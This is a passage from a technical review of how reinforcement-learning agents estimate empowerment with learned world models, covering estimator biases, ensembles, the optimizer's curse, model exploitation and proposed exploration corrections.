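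*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* uses a different method, Latent-GCE. One network compresses states, another compresses whole action sequences, and a third produces the matrix that links the two. The agent fits all three to real trajectories and then calculates capacity with the linear Gaussian formula. Capacity is not a linear function of the matrix, so errors that average to zero in the matrix need not average to zero in the capacity estimate, which the paper describes as unbiased. The agent also assumes the noise level instead of learning it. If the networks made all latent states ten times larger and the assumed noise stayed the same, the estimate could rise by about 3.3 bits for each strong direction.

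The paper compared five methods with an analytic map of the pendulum's empowerment. All five produced the right pattern for a ball in a box, but only Latent-GCE and the 2017 method of Karl and colleagues gave a pendulum map that resembled the analytic one. The maps were normalised, so the comparison tested whether the methods ranked states correctly, not whether their values in bits were right. The analytic map also used the linear Gaussian formula, with a matrix derived from the equations of motion, so the comparison tested how well Latent-GCE had learned the matrix but not whether the formula suits a pendulum.

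Across 10 random seeds, average empowerment had a lower relative standard deviation with Latent-GCE than with the competing methods. The paper used this measure because the methods' outputs were on different scales. A small spread shows that a method is repeatable, but ten runs with the same wrong noise level can all give nearly the same wrong estimate. Latent-GCE also needed a lot of data. Its pendulum map took about 200,000 steps to settle, whereas the Gaussian-process agent of Jung and colleagues reached the upright region after about 250 transitions.

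*INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) trains the compression that produces the latent state so that the guessing network can identify the action from two successive latent states. Compressing a real observation can't add information about the action, so the bound still holds for the world if the latent state depends only on what the agent observed. But Dreamer, a widely used family of latent world models, also feeds the previous action into the network that computes the latent state, as Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe in *Biased Dreams* (2026). A guessing network could then read the action from the latent state even if the action had changed nothing outside the agent, so the estimate could be too high even with real transitions.

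### Recent systems that use empowerment to explore

Newer methods often use empowerment to decide which data to collect, and an inaccurate estimate can still be useful for that. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains a dense model, in which every variable can affect every other, and a causal model, in which a mask removes links that appear irrelevant. A wrong mask can make the empowerment estimate too low by removing a real link from an action, or too high by keeping a false one.

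Their agent is meant to seek states where empowerment is higher in the causal model than in the dense one. In practice, it maximises only the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which can be high even where the causal model gives lower empowerment. Suppose two buttons do nothing, and the causal model correctly predicts red or green with equal probability for both. The dense model has learned a chance correlation and predicts red 90% of the time for the first button and 10% for the second. Empowerment is 0 in the causal model and 0.53 bits in the dense one, a difference of −0.53 bits, but the KL divergence is +0.74 bits, so the agent would seek out this state. It has no control there, though the state may be a good place to gather data because the models disagree about it.

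Cao and colleagues tested the system with three causal discovery methods in six environments, some with image observations. They report more accurate causal structure, faster learning and better final performance than other causal methods. These results support the system as a way to explore and learn tasks, but they are not evidence that its empowerment values are accurate.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, uses one-step empowerment to choose among 256 actions proposed by an agent learning a task. One network predicts the outcome of each action and another predicts the overall distribution of outcomes. Kobayashi chose these models for speed rather than accuracy and warns that modelling errors may lead the agent to prefer states where its actions increase uncertainty.

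The score can have this effect even with perfect models. For each action, let r be the first model's probability density at the action's average outcome, divided by the second model's density there. The score is ln r + 1/r − 1 nats, which is zero when r = 1 and positive otherwise. If r is 2, the score is 0.28 bits, and if r is ½, it is 0.44 bits. An action whose outcome is unusually unpredictable can have an r below 1 and so can score higher than a more reliable action. Where actions have no effect, any mismatch between the two models at the average outcome raises the score above zero.

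On two simple tasks, each run with 50 random seeds, a stronger preference for high-scoring actions helped a point find a goal but made it harder to keep a pole balanced. On three walking and running tasks, each run with eight seeds, always taking the highest-scoring action worked best for a two-legged walker, ignoring the score worked best for a four-legged one, and a mixture worked best for a simulated cheetah.

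### Predicted variance, ensembles and samples

A neural forward model often predicts a variance as well as a mean. Training fits this variance to the network's errors on its training data, so with enough data and a suitable model, the variance represents transition noise. In an unfamiliar state, the network can only extrapolate the variance, and nothing makes it grow with distance from the data as it does in a Gaussian process.

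The variance can also reflect a poor choice of model. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* shows that a single Gaussian fitted to two separate clusters of outcomes has a mean between them and a large variance. Suppose one action moves an object to −1 or +1 at random, and another moves it to −2 or +2. The actions never share an outcome, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. The fitted Gaussians differ only in variance, so the estimate is about 0.13 bits, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

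Researchers commonly represent epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If each network predicts a mean and a variance, the average variance represents noise and the variance of the means represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict that an object will stop at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm, each with a variance of 1 cm². The noise is then 1 cm², and epistemic uncertainty adds 2 cm².

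The agent still has to choose between averaging the networks' predictions and computing empowerment for each network separately. If three of five networks predict one wiring of two buttons and the other two predict the reverse, empowerment is 1 bit under each network but only 0.03 bits under their averaged prediction. An agent that keeps both values can see that the difference comes from disagreement between the networks. It can't detect an error that all five share, and shared errors are possible because the networks usually learn from the same data and have the same structure.

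Repeated samples from a single network cannot replace an ensemble, because their spread does not show whether the model has learned the dynamics. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) train one model to generate many possible futures for a robot, feed it different random inputs and call the resulting samples an ensemble. In their example, a closed drawer could contain any number of objects, so a model that has learned perfectly how drawers work should still produce varied samples until the robot looks inside. A model of a fair coin would keep producing varied samples forever. A badly trained model can also produce nearly identical samples. The spread reflects how ambiguous the future is given what the robot has seen, which is still useful for finding hidden goals, and the method improved success rates by up to 22% over a deterministic model.

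### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

Two papers from 2026 tested whether an agent can use these signals to detect that a latent model has become unreliable. Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds per task and a million steps of experience per run. They added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They rolled the model forward 50 steps from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions.

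The errors grew along the imagined paths, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. It stayed low on paths from familiar starts, and on paths from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level. Some fall was likely anyway, because Berger and colleagues had picked the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, but that doesn't explain why disagreement stayed low while errors kept growing. They suggest that the model pulls imagined paths back towards familiar states, whether or not the real system would go there. They base this on two-dimensional plots of the paths and present it as an observation, not a firm finding. The models also overestimated rewards along these paths. By contrast, when a model worked directly with physical coordinates, its predictions became unstable in unfamiliar territory and its ensemble disagreed strongly.

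Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, compared 17 measures of uncertainty on four latent world models. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze after training, so that the agent saw a new room with familiar walls. They scored each measure by the chance that it would rate a view of the new room as less familiar than a view of the old maze. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means the measure tends to rate the new room as more familiar. In a second test, they replaced the actions in imagined paths with random ones and measured the rise in uncertainty as a ratio, where 1 means no change.

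The table gives results for the entropy of the prediction, an ensemble of latent predictors, and the paper's own measure, called doubt. The random-action results are for a simulated walker.

| World model | New room: entropy | New room: ensemble | New room: doubt | Random actions: entropy | Random actions: ensemble | Random actions: doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
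| R2-Dreamer | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 3.11 |
| EMERALD | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 3.13 |
| OC-STORM | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 2.74 | 4.18 | 5.62 |

In DreamerV3, the two standard measures, entropy and the ensemble, both indicated that the new room was more familiar than the old maze, and they hardly changed when actions were random. An ensemble of separately trained copies of the whole model scored even worse in the new room, at 0.21. In OC-STORM, however, both standard measures changed clearly when actions were random, so how much an agent can trust an ensemble depends on the model it belongs to.

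The model's doubt about a transition is 2/(2 + S), where S is its evidence for that transition, so doubt falls from 1 towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Wen, Xu and colleagues point out that a standard DreamerV3 model in effect assigns every transition the same evidence, S = 198, including transitions it has never seen. Their version learns a separate S for each transition, with a penalty that reduces S wherever the data don't support it. In another test, they followed 48 imagined paths of 40 random actions each. Median doubt in their model rose above its usual range within ten steps, but doubt calculated with the same formula for an unmodified model stayed flat, even though the paths drifted just as far.

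Neither paper computed empowerment, so the implications for it are inferred. Computing empowerment means predicting the results of many actions that the agent would not normally take in its current state. The agent can have little experience of these actions in that state, even if it has plenty of experience with the state and each action separately. Suppose a robot has learned on dry floors that its four moves work 85% of the time, and its model predicts the same for a patch of ice, where they have no effect. If every network in its ensemble makes this mistake, the robot estimates 1.15 bits of empowerment without any disagreement between the networks, although the true value is 0. A Gaussian process that treated the ice as far from its data would give an estimate near zero.

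The pull towards familiar states could make an empowerment estimate too high or too low. If a robot has fallen and can't get up, but its model predicts that it will stand again, four action sequences might appear to lead to four different poses and give an estimate of 2 bits. If the model instead predicts the same familiar running motion for all four sequences, the estimate could leave out control that the robot has. Berger and colleagues' setup could test this, because it already runs the same actions in the model and in the simulator. Researchers would only need to try many action sequences from each starting state and compare the capacity in the model with the capacity in the simulator.

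## What happens when an agent seeks out high estimates

An agent that seeks empowerment compares many states and heads for the one with the highest estimate. That estimate can be high because the agent has real control there or because its model is wrong about the state. Model exploitation is an optimiser's tendency to choose states or actions that score well only because the model is wrong. The agent can discover an overestimate by gathering data in the state it chose, but it doesn't get the chance to discover underestimates because it avoids those states.

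### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect of selection in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero, the highest estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to rank first if its value is overestimated.

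Suppose an agent compares 100 states that all have a true empowerment of 2 bits, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The largest of 100 such errors is on average 2.51 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate is on average about 2.75 bits, or 0.75 bits too high. The average overestimate would be 0.46 bits with 10 states and 0.97 bits with 1,000. Maximising over actions within each capacity estimate can add further bias.

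Real differences between the options weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. This falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. If true empowerment in the example with 100 states also varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the winner's estimate would be about 1.06 bits above the average state, and half of that difference would be real.

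Errors are rarely the same size in every state. Suppose again that all 100 states have equal true empowerment, but the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits in 90 familiar states and 0.6 bits in the 10 unfamiliar ones. One of the unfamiliar states then has the highest estimate about 98% of the time, and that estimate is about 0.9 bits too high.

Using an averaged model avoids the optimizer's curse if the agent's prior is right. The averaged model's capacity is never higher than the average capacity of the candidate models, which is the empowerment the agent should expect. This is also true of the state the agent chooses, because it chooses using only the data that went into its beliefs. On average, it will have at least as much control there as it estimated. Smith and Winkler's remedy, a Bayesian adjustment of each estimate, relies on the same reasoning.

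### Longer plans and gradient search

Planning further ahead gives the agent more states to choose from. On the open grid where an agent can move in four directions or stand still, it can reach 5 cells in one step, 61 in five and 221 in ten. If all the cells are equally good and the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.35, 0.70 and 0.83 bits respectively. Neighbouring cells usually have similar errors, so there are effectively fewer candidates. But the errors tend to grow with distance, because the agent applies its model once for every step.

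*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses this for agents that maximise a reward. It calls a model exploitable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the model but lower under the true dynamics. It proves that if the model's ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking, and neither treats every policy as equally good, then the two rankings reverse at least one pair. This holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. The theorem doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a search will find it.

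A second result limits the size of the reversals. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and every prediction is within δ of the truth in total variation distance. Then no reversal is larger than δ times the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the limit is 1, out of a maximum total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100, the limit and the maximum total reward are both 100, so the result doesn't exclude reversals of any possible size.

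These results assume that the reward function is the same in the model and in the world. But an agent that seeks empowerment computes its reward from the model, so errors in the modelled dynamics affect both where it expects to end up and how much control it expects to have there. The agent can therefore rank two neighbouring states wrongly even if its model predicts perfectly how to reach them.

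The search method also matters. If the model is differentiable, an agent can raise its estimate by following the gradient, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) suggests for empowerment. The gradient is the direction in which a small change raises the estimate fastest, and it includes the slopes of the model's errors.

Suppose 1,000 numbers describe a plan, and errors in the model give the empowerment estimate a false slope of 0.1 bits per unit in each number. A gradient step that changes every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the estimate by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 bit, and none of that gain is real. If the agent instead changes each number by 0.01 in a random direction, the false gains and losses mostly cancel, and the estimate typically changes by 0.03 bits. The best of 100 such random changes adds about 0.08 bits.

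Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured a difference of this kind. They had agents plan a route to a goal in a learned model, then ran the plans in a simulator and compared the real distance to the goal with the predicted one. In a maze task, the gap between the two grew as gradient search improved the plan. It stayed close to zero with the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans and concentrates on the best ones. Gradient search succeeded 68% of the time and the cross-entropy method 92%.

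Gradient search doesn't always fail in this way. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested it on 24 simulated control tasks and found that it could outperform planning by sampling. Their agent took a few plans from a trained policy, improved each with a single gradient step, looked only three steps ahead and replanned after every action. It also penalised plans with uncertain values. These choices all limit how far the search can move from familiar behaviour.

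### Evidence from model-based reinforcement learning

The best-known early case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom by letting it practise only inside a learned model of the game. In some runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

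The model's temperature setting controlled how random its predictions were. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived, with a maximum of 2,100. An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
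| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the temperature in the first row, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent could score highly without searching for weaknesses. That makes this row less clear evidence of exploitation than the vanishing fireballs. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but in an empowerment calculation it would also lower the estimate where the agent really has control.

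In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video model and tested them in the environment that the model imitated. During training, success in the model could keep rising while success in the environment lagged behind. When they retrained the model on recordings of the improved policy, the gap narrowed.

Another test varied the source of the data but kept the amount the same. A model trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy led to an average success rate of 77.5% on two sets of tasks. With 1,500 of those recordings and 1,000 of the improved policy, the rate was 82.5%. The second model's training data included situations that the improved policy reaches. Even with 1,500 recordings of the original policy, training in the model raised success from 50.0% to 75.8%, so exploitation did not cancel the benefit of that training.

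*DreamTrue* (2026) shows errors that a search could exploit. It ran the actions of four robot policies in both a video model and a simulator, and compared the success rates under 24 conditions. The baseline model made bad policies look better than they were but hardly changed the scores of good ones. A line fitted to its results implies a predicted success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails in the simulator, and 91% for one that succeeds there 90% of the time. The excess came largely from failed grasps that the model showed as successful. After further training to make the model follow the robot's actions, the average error in predicted success fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

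No published experiment seems to have measured the same thing for empowerment, by letting an agent maximise a learned estimate and then comparing that estimate with the true value in the states the agent chose. The concern that agents would inflate their empowerment estimates this way therefore rests on derivation and analogy with reward.

The nearest case is *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020), which trained a simulated four-legged robot to develop different skills. The reward was the mutual information between a skill's label and the states that followed, estimated by a network that guessed the label from predicted states. The paper warns that if the world model is very confident, the policy can earn this reward by lifting a foot 9 cm for one skill and 10 cm for another. In one run, the skills all seemed to turn the robot clockwise. Adding noise to the guessing network's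 input made the skills differ more. The problem here is that the noise floor is too low, and the paper did not measure how much of the reward was false.

### Why overestimates are easier to correct

An agent that keeps learning has some protection from the optimizer's curse. If it overestimates its empowerment in a state, it goes there, tries its actions and sees what they do. On the sheer ice, for example, nine more trials of each action bring a fitted model's average estimate down from 1.41 bits to about 0.16.

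An underestimate has the opposite effect, because the agent avoids what it underestimates and so collects less data about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

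Suppose a room has two buttons that each light their own lamp 90% of the time, so the agent's true empowerment there is 0.53 bits. The agent already knows that the room next door offers 0.4 bits. It presses each button once, fits a model to the results and chooses whichever room has the higher estimate.

The two presses light different lamps with probability 0.82. In that case, the agent estimates its empowerment at 1 bit and stays, and its estimate falls to 0.53 bits as it keeps pressing the buttons. With probability 0.18, both presses light the same lamp. The agent then estimates 0 bits and leaves, so it never corrects the error.

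After the first two presses, the agent's average estimate is 0.82 bits, which is 0.29 bits too high. In the long run it is 0.82 × 0.53, or 0.44 bits, which is 0.10 bits too low. The bias changes direction because only the overestimates lead to more data.

Occasional visits to unpromising states would reduce the bias but not necessarily remove it. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains if a learner samples an option less often after a poor result, even without avoiding it completely. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect but also makes learners more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

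*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* includes the loop, since the agent repeatedly retrains its model on its own transitions. According to the paper, this should make the empowerment values more accurate. But unless the agent has some reason to visit unfamiliar states, the values would improve mainly for the states it already visits.

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) describes a similar problem in skill discovery methods, which reward behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. The classifier hasn't been trained on new states, so a skill that reaches them earns little reward at first and the agent has little reason to develop it. This is closer to direct evidence than the reward studies are, because the reward is an estimate of mutual information and the error makes that estimate too low.

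### When correction fails

Correction requires the agent to visit the states it overestimates, survive the mistake and learn from what it sees.

An agent that learns from fixed data can't check a high estimate by visiting the state. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) notes that agents exploit model errors mostly where data are thin, and gives the example of a maze model that lets an agent pass through walls. Without new data, an empowerment estimate from such a model stays too high.

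Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model by asking people which of two imagined paths looks more physically realistic. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, though a program that knew the true dynamics made the comparisons instead of people. The test measured the model's predictions and did not examine how an agent behaved when using the repaired model.

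In **irreversible states**, the agent discovers its mistake too late to undo it. Suppose a model predicts 2 bits of empowerment at the bottom of a pit, where the true value is 0. The agent climbs in and its estimate soon falls to 0, but it can't get out. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, because among many traps the agent is most likely to enter the one whose empowerment it overestimates most.

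More data also can't help if the **model class** doesn't include the truth. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) observes that whatever a model leaves out will look like randomness to the agent. Suppose two buttons light a red and a green lamp, and the wiring swaps after every press. A model that doesn't track the presses will predict that each button lights each lamp half the time. The agent becomes increasingly certain that its empowerment is 0, although the true value is 1 bit before every press.

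The error can also go the other way, because a model that can't represent noise keeps overestimating control however much data the agent collects.

The agent may also train on imagined outcomes and never compare them with real ones. More training then only moves its estimate closer to the capacity of the learned model, even if its true empowerment is far lower.

Finally, new data may correct one error while the search finds another. Agrawal and colleagues ran their gradient planner's plans in the simulator and retrained the model on the results. This raised success from 68% to 88% in one maze but did not change it on two other tasks, and the gap between model and simulator did not shrink. They conclude that missing data was not necessarily the cause. Training on slightly altered inputs, chosen to maximize the model's errors, made the predictions vary more smoothly and did reduce the gap.

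Jiang and colleagues had more success with new data, possibly because their policy improved gradually from sampled attempts, whereas Agrawal's planner could follow the model's gradients to a new error each time it planned.

### Which error should dominate

With an averaged model, underestimates should dominate early in learning. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior and presses each button once in the room where the buttons work 90% of the time. If the buttons light different lamps, the agent gives each button a two-thirds chance of lighting the same lamp again and estimates its empowerment at 0.08 bits. If both buttons light the same lamp, its estimate is 0. Either way it leaves for the room with 0.4 bits, so it always misses the better room, whereas the agent with a fitted model misses it 18% of the time. A fitted model's overestimates can therefore help an agent explore, as long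 as its mistakes do little harm and it can learn from them.

With a fitted model, overestimates of empowerment should dominate at first wherever the world is noisy. Once the agent has tested the states it rated highly, the remaining errors are mostly underestimates of states it avoids.

Using an ensemble mean, the average of the empowerment values computed for each network separately, reduces overstatement more when the networks' errors are more independent. Suppose each of five networks has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, and the agent picks the state with the highest estimate from 100 states with equal true empowerment. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the overstatement for that state from 0.75 to 0.34 bits. If every pair of networks has errors with a correlation of 0.8, the overstatement is still 0.69 bits. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all five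 networks share, such as one from being fitted to the same few trials on the ice.

The table sets out these predictions for a model class that includes the truth. No experiment has tested them for empowerment.

| Estimate | Early in learning | Late, if the agent can test its choices | Late, if it learns only from fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | Too low, most of all in unfamiliar states | Too low in states it avoids | Too low, including on average in the state it chooses |
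| Fitted model | Too high in noisy states | Too low in states it avoids | Too high in the state it chooses |
| Ensemble mean | Too high where the networks share errors | Too low in states it avoids | Too high in the state it chooses, by less if the networks' errors are independent |

The averaged model's row also assumes a correct prior, which a Gaussian process with fitted settings does not quite have. Such a model can overestimate empowerment on a small noisy patch, where its fitted noise level is too low, and an agent that maximised the estimate would go there. A few visits would hardly change the fitted noise level, so the estimate might not come down until the agent had stayed long enough for the patch to make up a large part of its data.

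## Corrections: rewarding useful ignorance and discounting doubtful control

An averaged model can leave out control that the agent could learn to use, and a fitted model can predict control that doesn't exist. Some proposed corrections raise a state's score where the agent could learn something useful, and others lower it where the predicted control is doubtful. The two kinds of correction can move the same state's score in opposite directions, so the right choice depends on which mistake would do more harm.

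### Comparing two averages

An agent with an ensemble can compute both the ensemble mean and the capacity of the networks' averaged prediction. By the earlier identity, the gap between them reflects how much knowing the true dynamics would help the agent tell actions apart, so a large gap suggests the agent would gain control by learning them.

If half the networks predict each wiring in the state with two buttons and unknown wiring, the ensemble mean is 1 bit and the averaged model gives 0, so the gap is 1 bit. In the state where a fair coin decides which lamp lights, networks that have learned this all predict even odds for either button, so both estimates and the gap are 0.

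But the networks first have to learn about the coin. Suppose an agent enters a new room and thinks three possibilities are equally likely: one wiring, the reverse wiring, or a coin. It then presses buttons and updates its beliefs.

| What the agent has seen | Ensemble mean (bits) | Averaged model (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| One press | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
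| Five presses that fit one wiring | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Presses that fit neither wiring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the room does have a coin, the agent needs only three presses on average to see results that fit neither wiring, and it then no longer has a reason to stay.

The gap also leaves out ignorance unrelated to control. Suppose the agent knows that the buttons do nothing but doesn't know how often the lamp is red. The networks disagree about the lamp, so a bonus for disagreement would keep the agent there to study it. But each network gives a capacity of 0, so the gap is 0.

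When networks have little data, a gap can appear even where there is nothing to learn. Suppose five networks each learn from their own ten trials of each action on the ice. By the earlier bias formula, the ensemble mean is about 0.16 bits. The averaged prediction pools all fifty trials of each action and gives about 0.03 bits, which leaves a false gap of 0.13 bits. More data would shrink this gap.

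The method requires a lot of computation. To choose each action, the pendulum agent of Jung and colleagues followed 125 action sequences from each of five possible next states, for a total of 625 sequences and five capacity calculations. With five networks, it would need 3,125 sequences and 30 capacity calculations. It would also need to follow each whole sequence within one network before averaging.

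The ensemble also has to include the correct model. If each of five networks settles on one of two wirings at random, all five agree in 1 case out of 16. The gap is then 0 and the agent trusts the shared wiring, which is wrong in half of those cases. With ten networks, all agree in 1 case out of 512. But extra networks don't help if they all make the same mistake, and ensembles attached to latent world models often agree on states absent from their training data. No published exploration method seems to use this gap as its reward, so the case for it is theoretical.

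### Rewarding a better estimate

Older exploration rewards don't distinguish ignorance from noise. Novelty rewards favor rarely visited states, and prediction-error rewards favor outcomes the agent's model got wrong. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that noisy places keep generating both rewards, as a television showing static would. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* contrasts these rewards with learning progress, which rewards changes in the model's parameters. A model of static soon stops improving, so the learning-progress reward stops too.

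Learning progress still rewards the agent for modelling things it can't affect. In *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*, Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding improvements in the agent's empowerment estimator instead. In simple grid worlds, their agent remained interested in the whole state space but concentrated on places where it appeared to have more influence. It avoided very random areas and traps that limited its control.

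Becker-Ehmck (2022), in *Latent State-Space Models for Control*, motivates empowerment gain by arguing that a learned model has to simulate only the parts of the world the agent needs in order to interact with it. Becker-Ehmck tested the thesis's other methods on a real drone and a robot arm, but describes empowerment gain as still "theoretical and conceptual". Garg and colleagues add that the method needs a finite list of actions and that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

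The cell with four unmarked buttons shows how such a reward could work. An agent with an averaged model starts at 0 bits. Pressing one button raises its estimate to 1 bit, because it can now distinguish that button's destination from everywhere else. Pressing a second button raises the estimate to 1.585 bits, and pressing a third raises it to 2, because the last button must lead to the remaining cell. The gains are 1, 0.585 and 0.415 bits, and further presses add nothing. With a correct prior, the gap between the ensemble mean and the averaged model is the most the agent can expect to gain in total, so it can't keep collecting the reward by staying in one place.

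A better estimate of empowerment can be lower than the one it replaces. Rewarding increases in the estimate would therefore penalise a grid agent for discovering that its controls are less reliable than it had assumed. Rewarding changes in either direction would avoid this, but it would also reward random jumps in an estimate fitted to a few trials.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, describe a dispute about whether an agent needs a separate reward for learning. One view is that seeking empowerment doesn't lead an agent to improve its model, because empowerment can be high where there is nothing left to learn. The other is that seeking empowerment should improve the model, because an agent can't control its future without an accurate one.

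They trained one network to predict the next sensor reading from the current one, and another that also received the action. On each real transition, the agent earned a bonus equal to how much including the action reduced the prediction error. They compared this agent with a "curious" agent, which earned a larger bonus for readings that a network compressed poorly, and with a baseline with neither bonus. All three also received a reward for completing the task. The table gives the average number of time steps to success over ten runs, with failed runs counted as 10 million steps.

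| Task | Baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Find a key and open a door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Find a key along a corridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The curious agent was fastest in the first task and the empowerment agent in the third. In the second, the differences were statistically significant only when Massari and colleagues excluded one unusually slow run. These results support empowerment as a way to explore, but they don't settle the dispute, because task speed doesn't measure model accuracy. The reward also rises when the network that isn't given the action predicts badly, so it can be high in an unfamiliar place where the agent has little control.

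### Mean plus variance

In 2025, Obst, Weigend and Graf, in *Empowerment Under Uncertainty*, proposed a reward that combines control with uncertainty about it. Their method, BAERLE, gives the agent

reward = α × (mean empowerment) + β × (variance of empowerment)

where α and β are weights. If mean empowerment is below a small threshold δ, the reward is 0. The threshold is there to keep the agent away from transitions that are unpredictable and uncontrollable.

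Obst and colleagues intend the variance to represent epistemic uncertainty, but the method has no clear way to measure it. BAERLE uses 100 "particles", each a possible action. Over 50 rounds, it moves them towards actions whose predicted outcomes stand out from the average while keeping them spread out. Because all the predictions come from one fitted model, the particles can show which actions score highly under that model but not whether the model is right.

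The problem shows up in a discrete version of the rule, which gives each action a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. The score measures how much the action's outcomes differ from the average outcome. Suppose an agent knows for certain that two buttons light a red lamp and a third lights a green one. Each red button settles at a weight of 29% and a score of 0.77 bits, and the green button at 41% and 1.27 bits. If the variance in the reward is the spread of these scores (Obst and colleagues don't define it exactly), the agent keeps earning a bonus although it has nothing left to learn.

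Now suppose the agent's fitted model swaps the effects of two buttons. Each button has a score of 1 bit, so the variance is 0 and the agent earns no bonus for the state, even though it is wrong about both buttons.

Computing empowerment separately for each network in an ensemble would fix only part of this. The variance would then reflect real disagreement only about how much control the agent has. If half the networks predict each wiring, empowerment is 1 bit under every network and the variance is still 0, although the gap between the ensemble mean and the averaged model's empowerment is 1 bit. The threshold, however, would work well with an ensemble mean, which is 1 bit for the unknown wiring and 0 for the coin. With an averaged model, it would remove the reward in both states.

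Obst and colleagues write that early experiments on stochastic control tasks produced diverse and structured behaviour. They had not finished a full evaluation or compared BAERLE with other exploration methods.

### Combining empowerment with information gain

*From Curiosity to Competence*, by Fryderyk Mantiuk, Hanqi Zhou and Charley Wu, most directly compares empowerment with rewards for learning. Their agent starts in the corner of a grid world and has to pass through a bottleneck of walls and deadly lava to reach the rest. Beyond the bottleneck, it can reach a larger area by a shortcut over slippery ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

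The first agent kept a table of transition counts and ran for 10,000 steps in each of 5 rounds. It received a reward for novelty, information gain, empowerment, or a combination of the last two. Information gain measured how much the agent expected its next observation to change the table.

The agent that sought only information gain discovered the most states, but it often slid into lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The agent that sought only empowerment stayed at its starting position and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided uncontrollable cells once it recognised them, and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

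Information gain kept drawing the agent to the ice because random outcomes take longer to learn. Suppose an agent has pressed a button twice and seen one red lamp and one green. A third press changes the observed share of red from one half to one third or two thirds, an information gain of 0.08 bits. After ten presses split evenly between red and green, another press still adds 0.006 bits. An agent that records outcomes in a table learns a reliable button almost completely from one press, so it soon has more to gain from the random one.

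It is less clear why the empowerment agent stayed where it was, but ignorance is one possible cause. The table starts with a uniform prior, so empowerment is 0 in any state where the agent has tried nothing. The update rule weights new data so heavily that a single trial raises the observed outcome's normalised probability to about 99%. On ordinary floor, the estimate rises to just under 1 bit after the agent tries one of the three actions, and to about 1.57 bits after it tries all three. The agent would soon give its starting position a high estimate, while unvisited states remained at 0.

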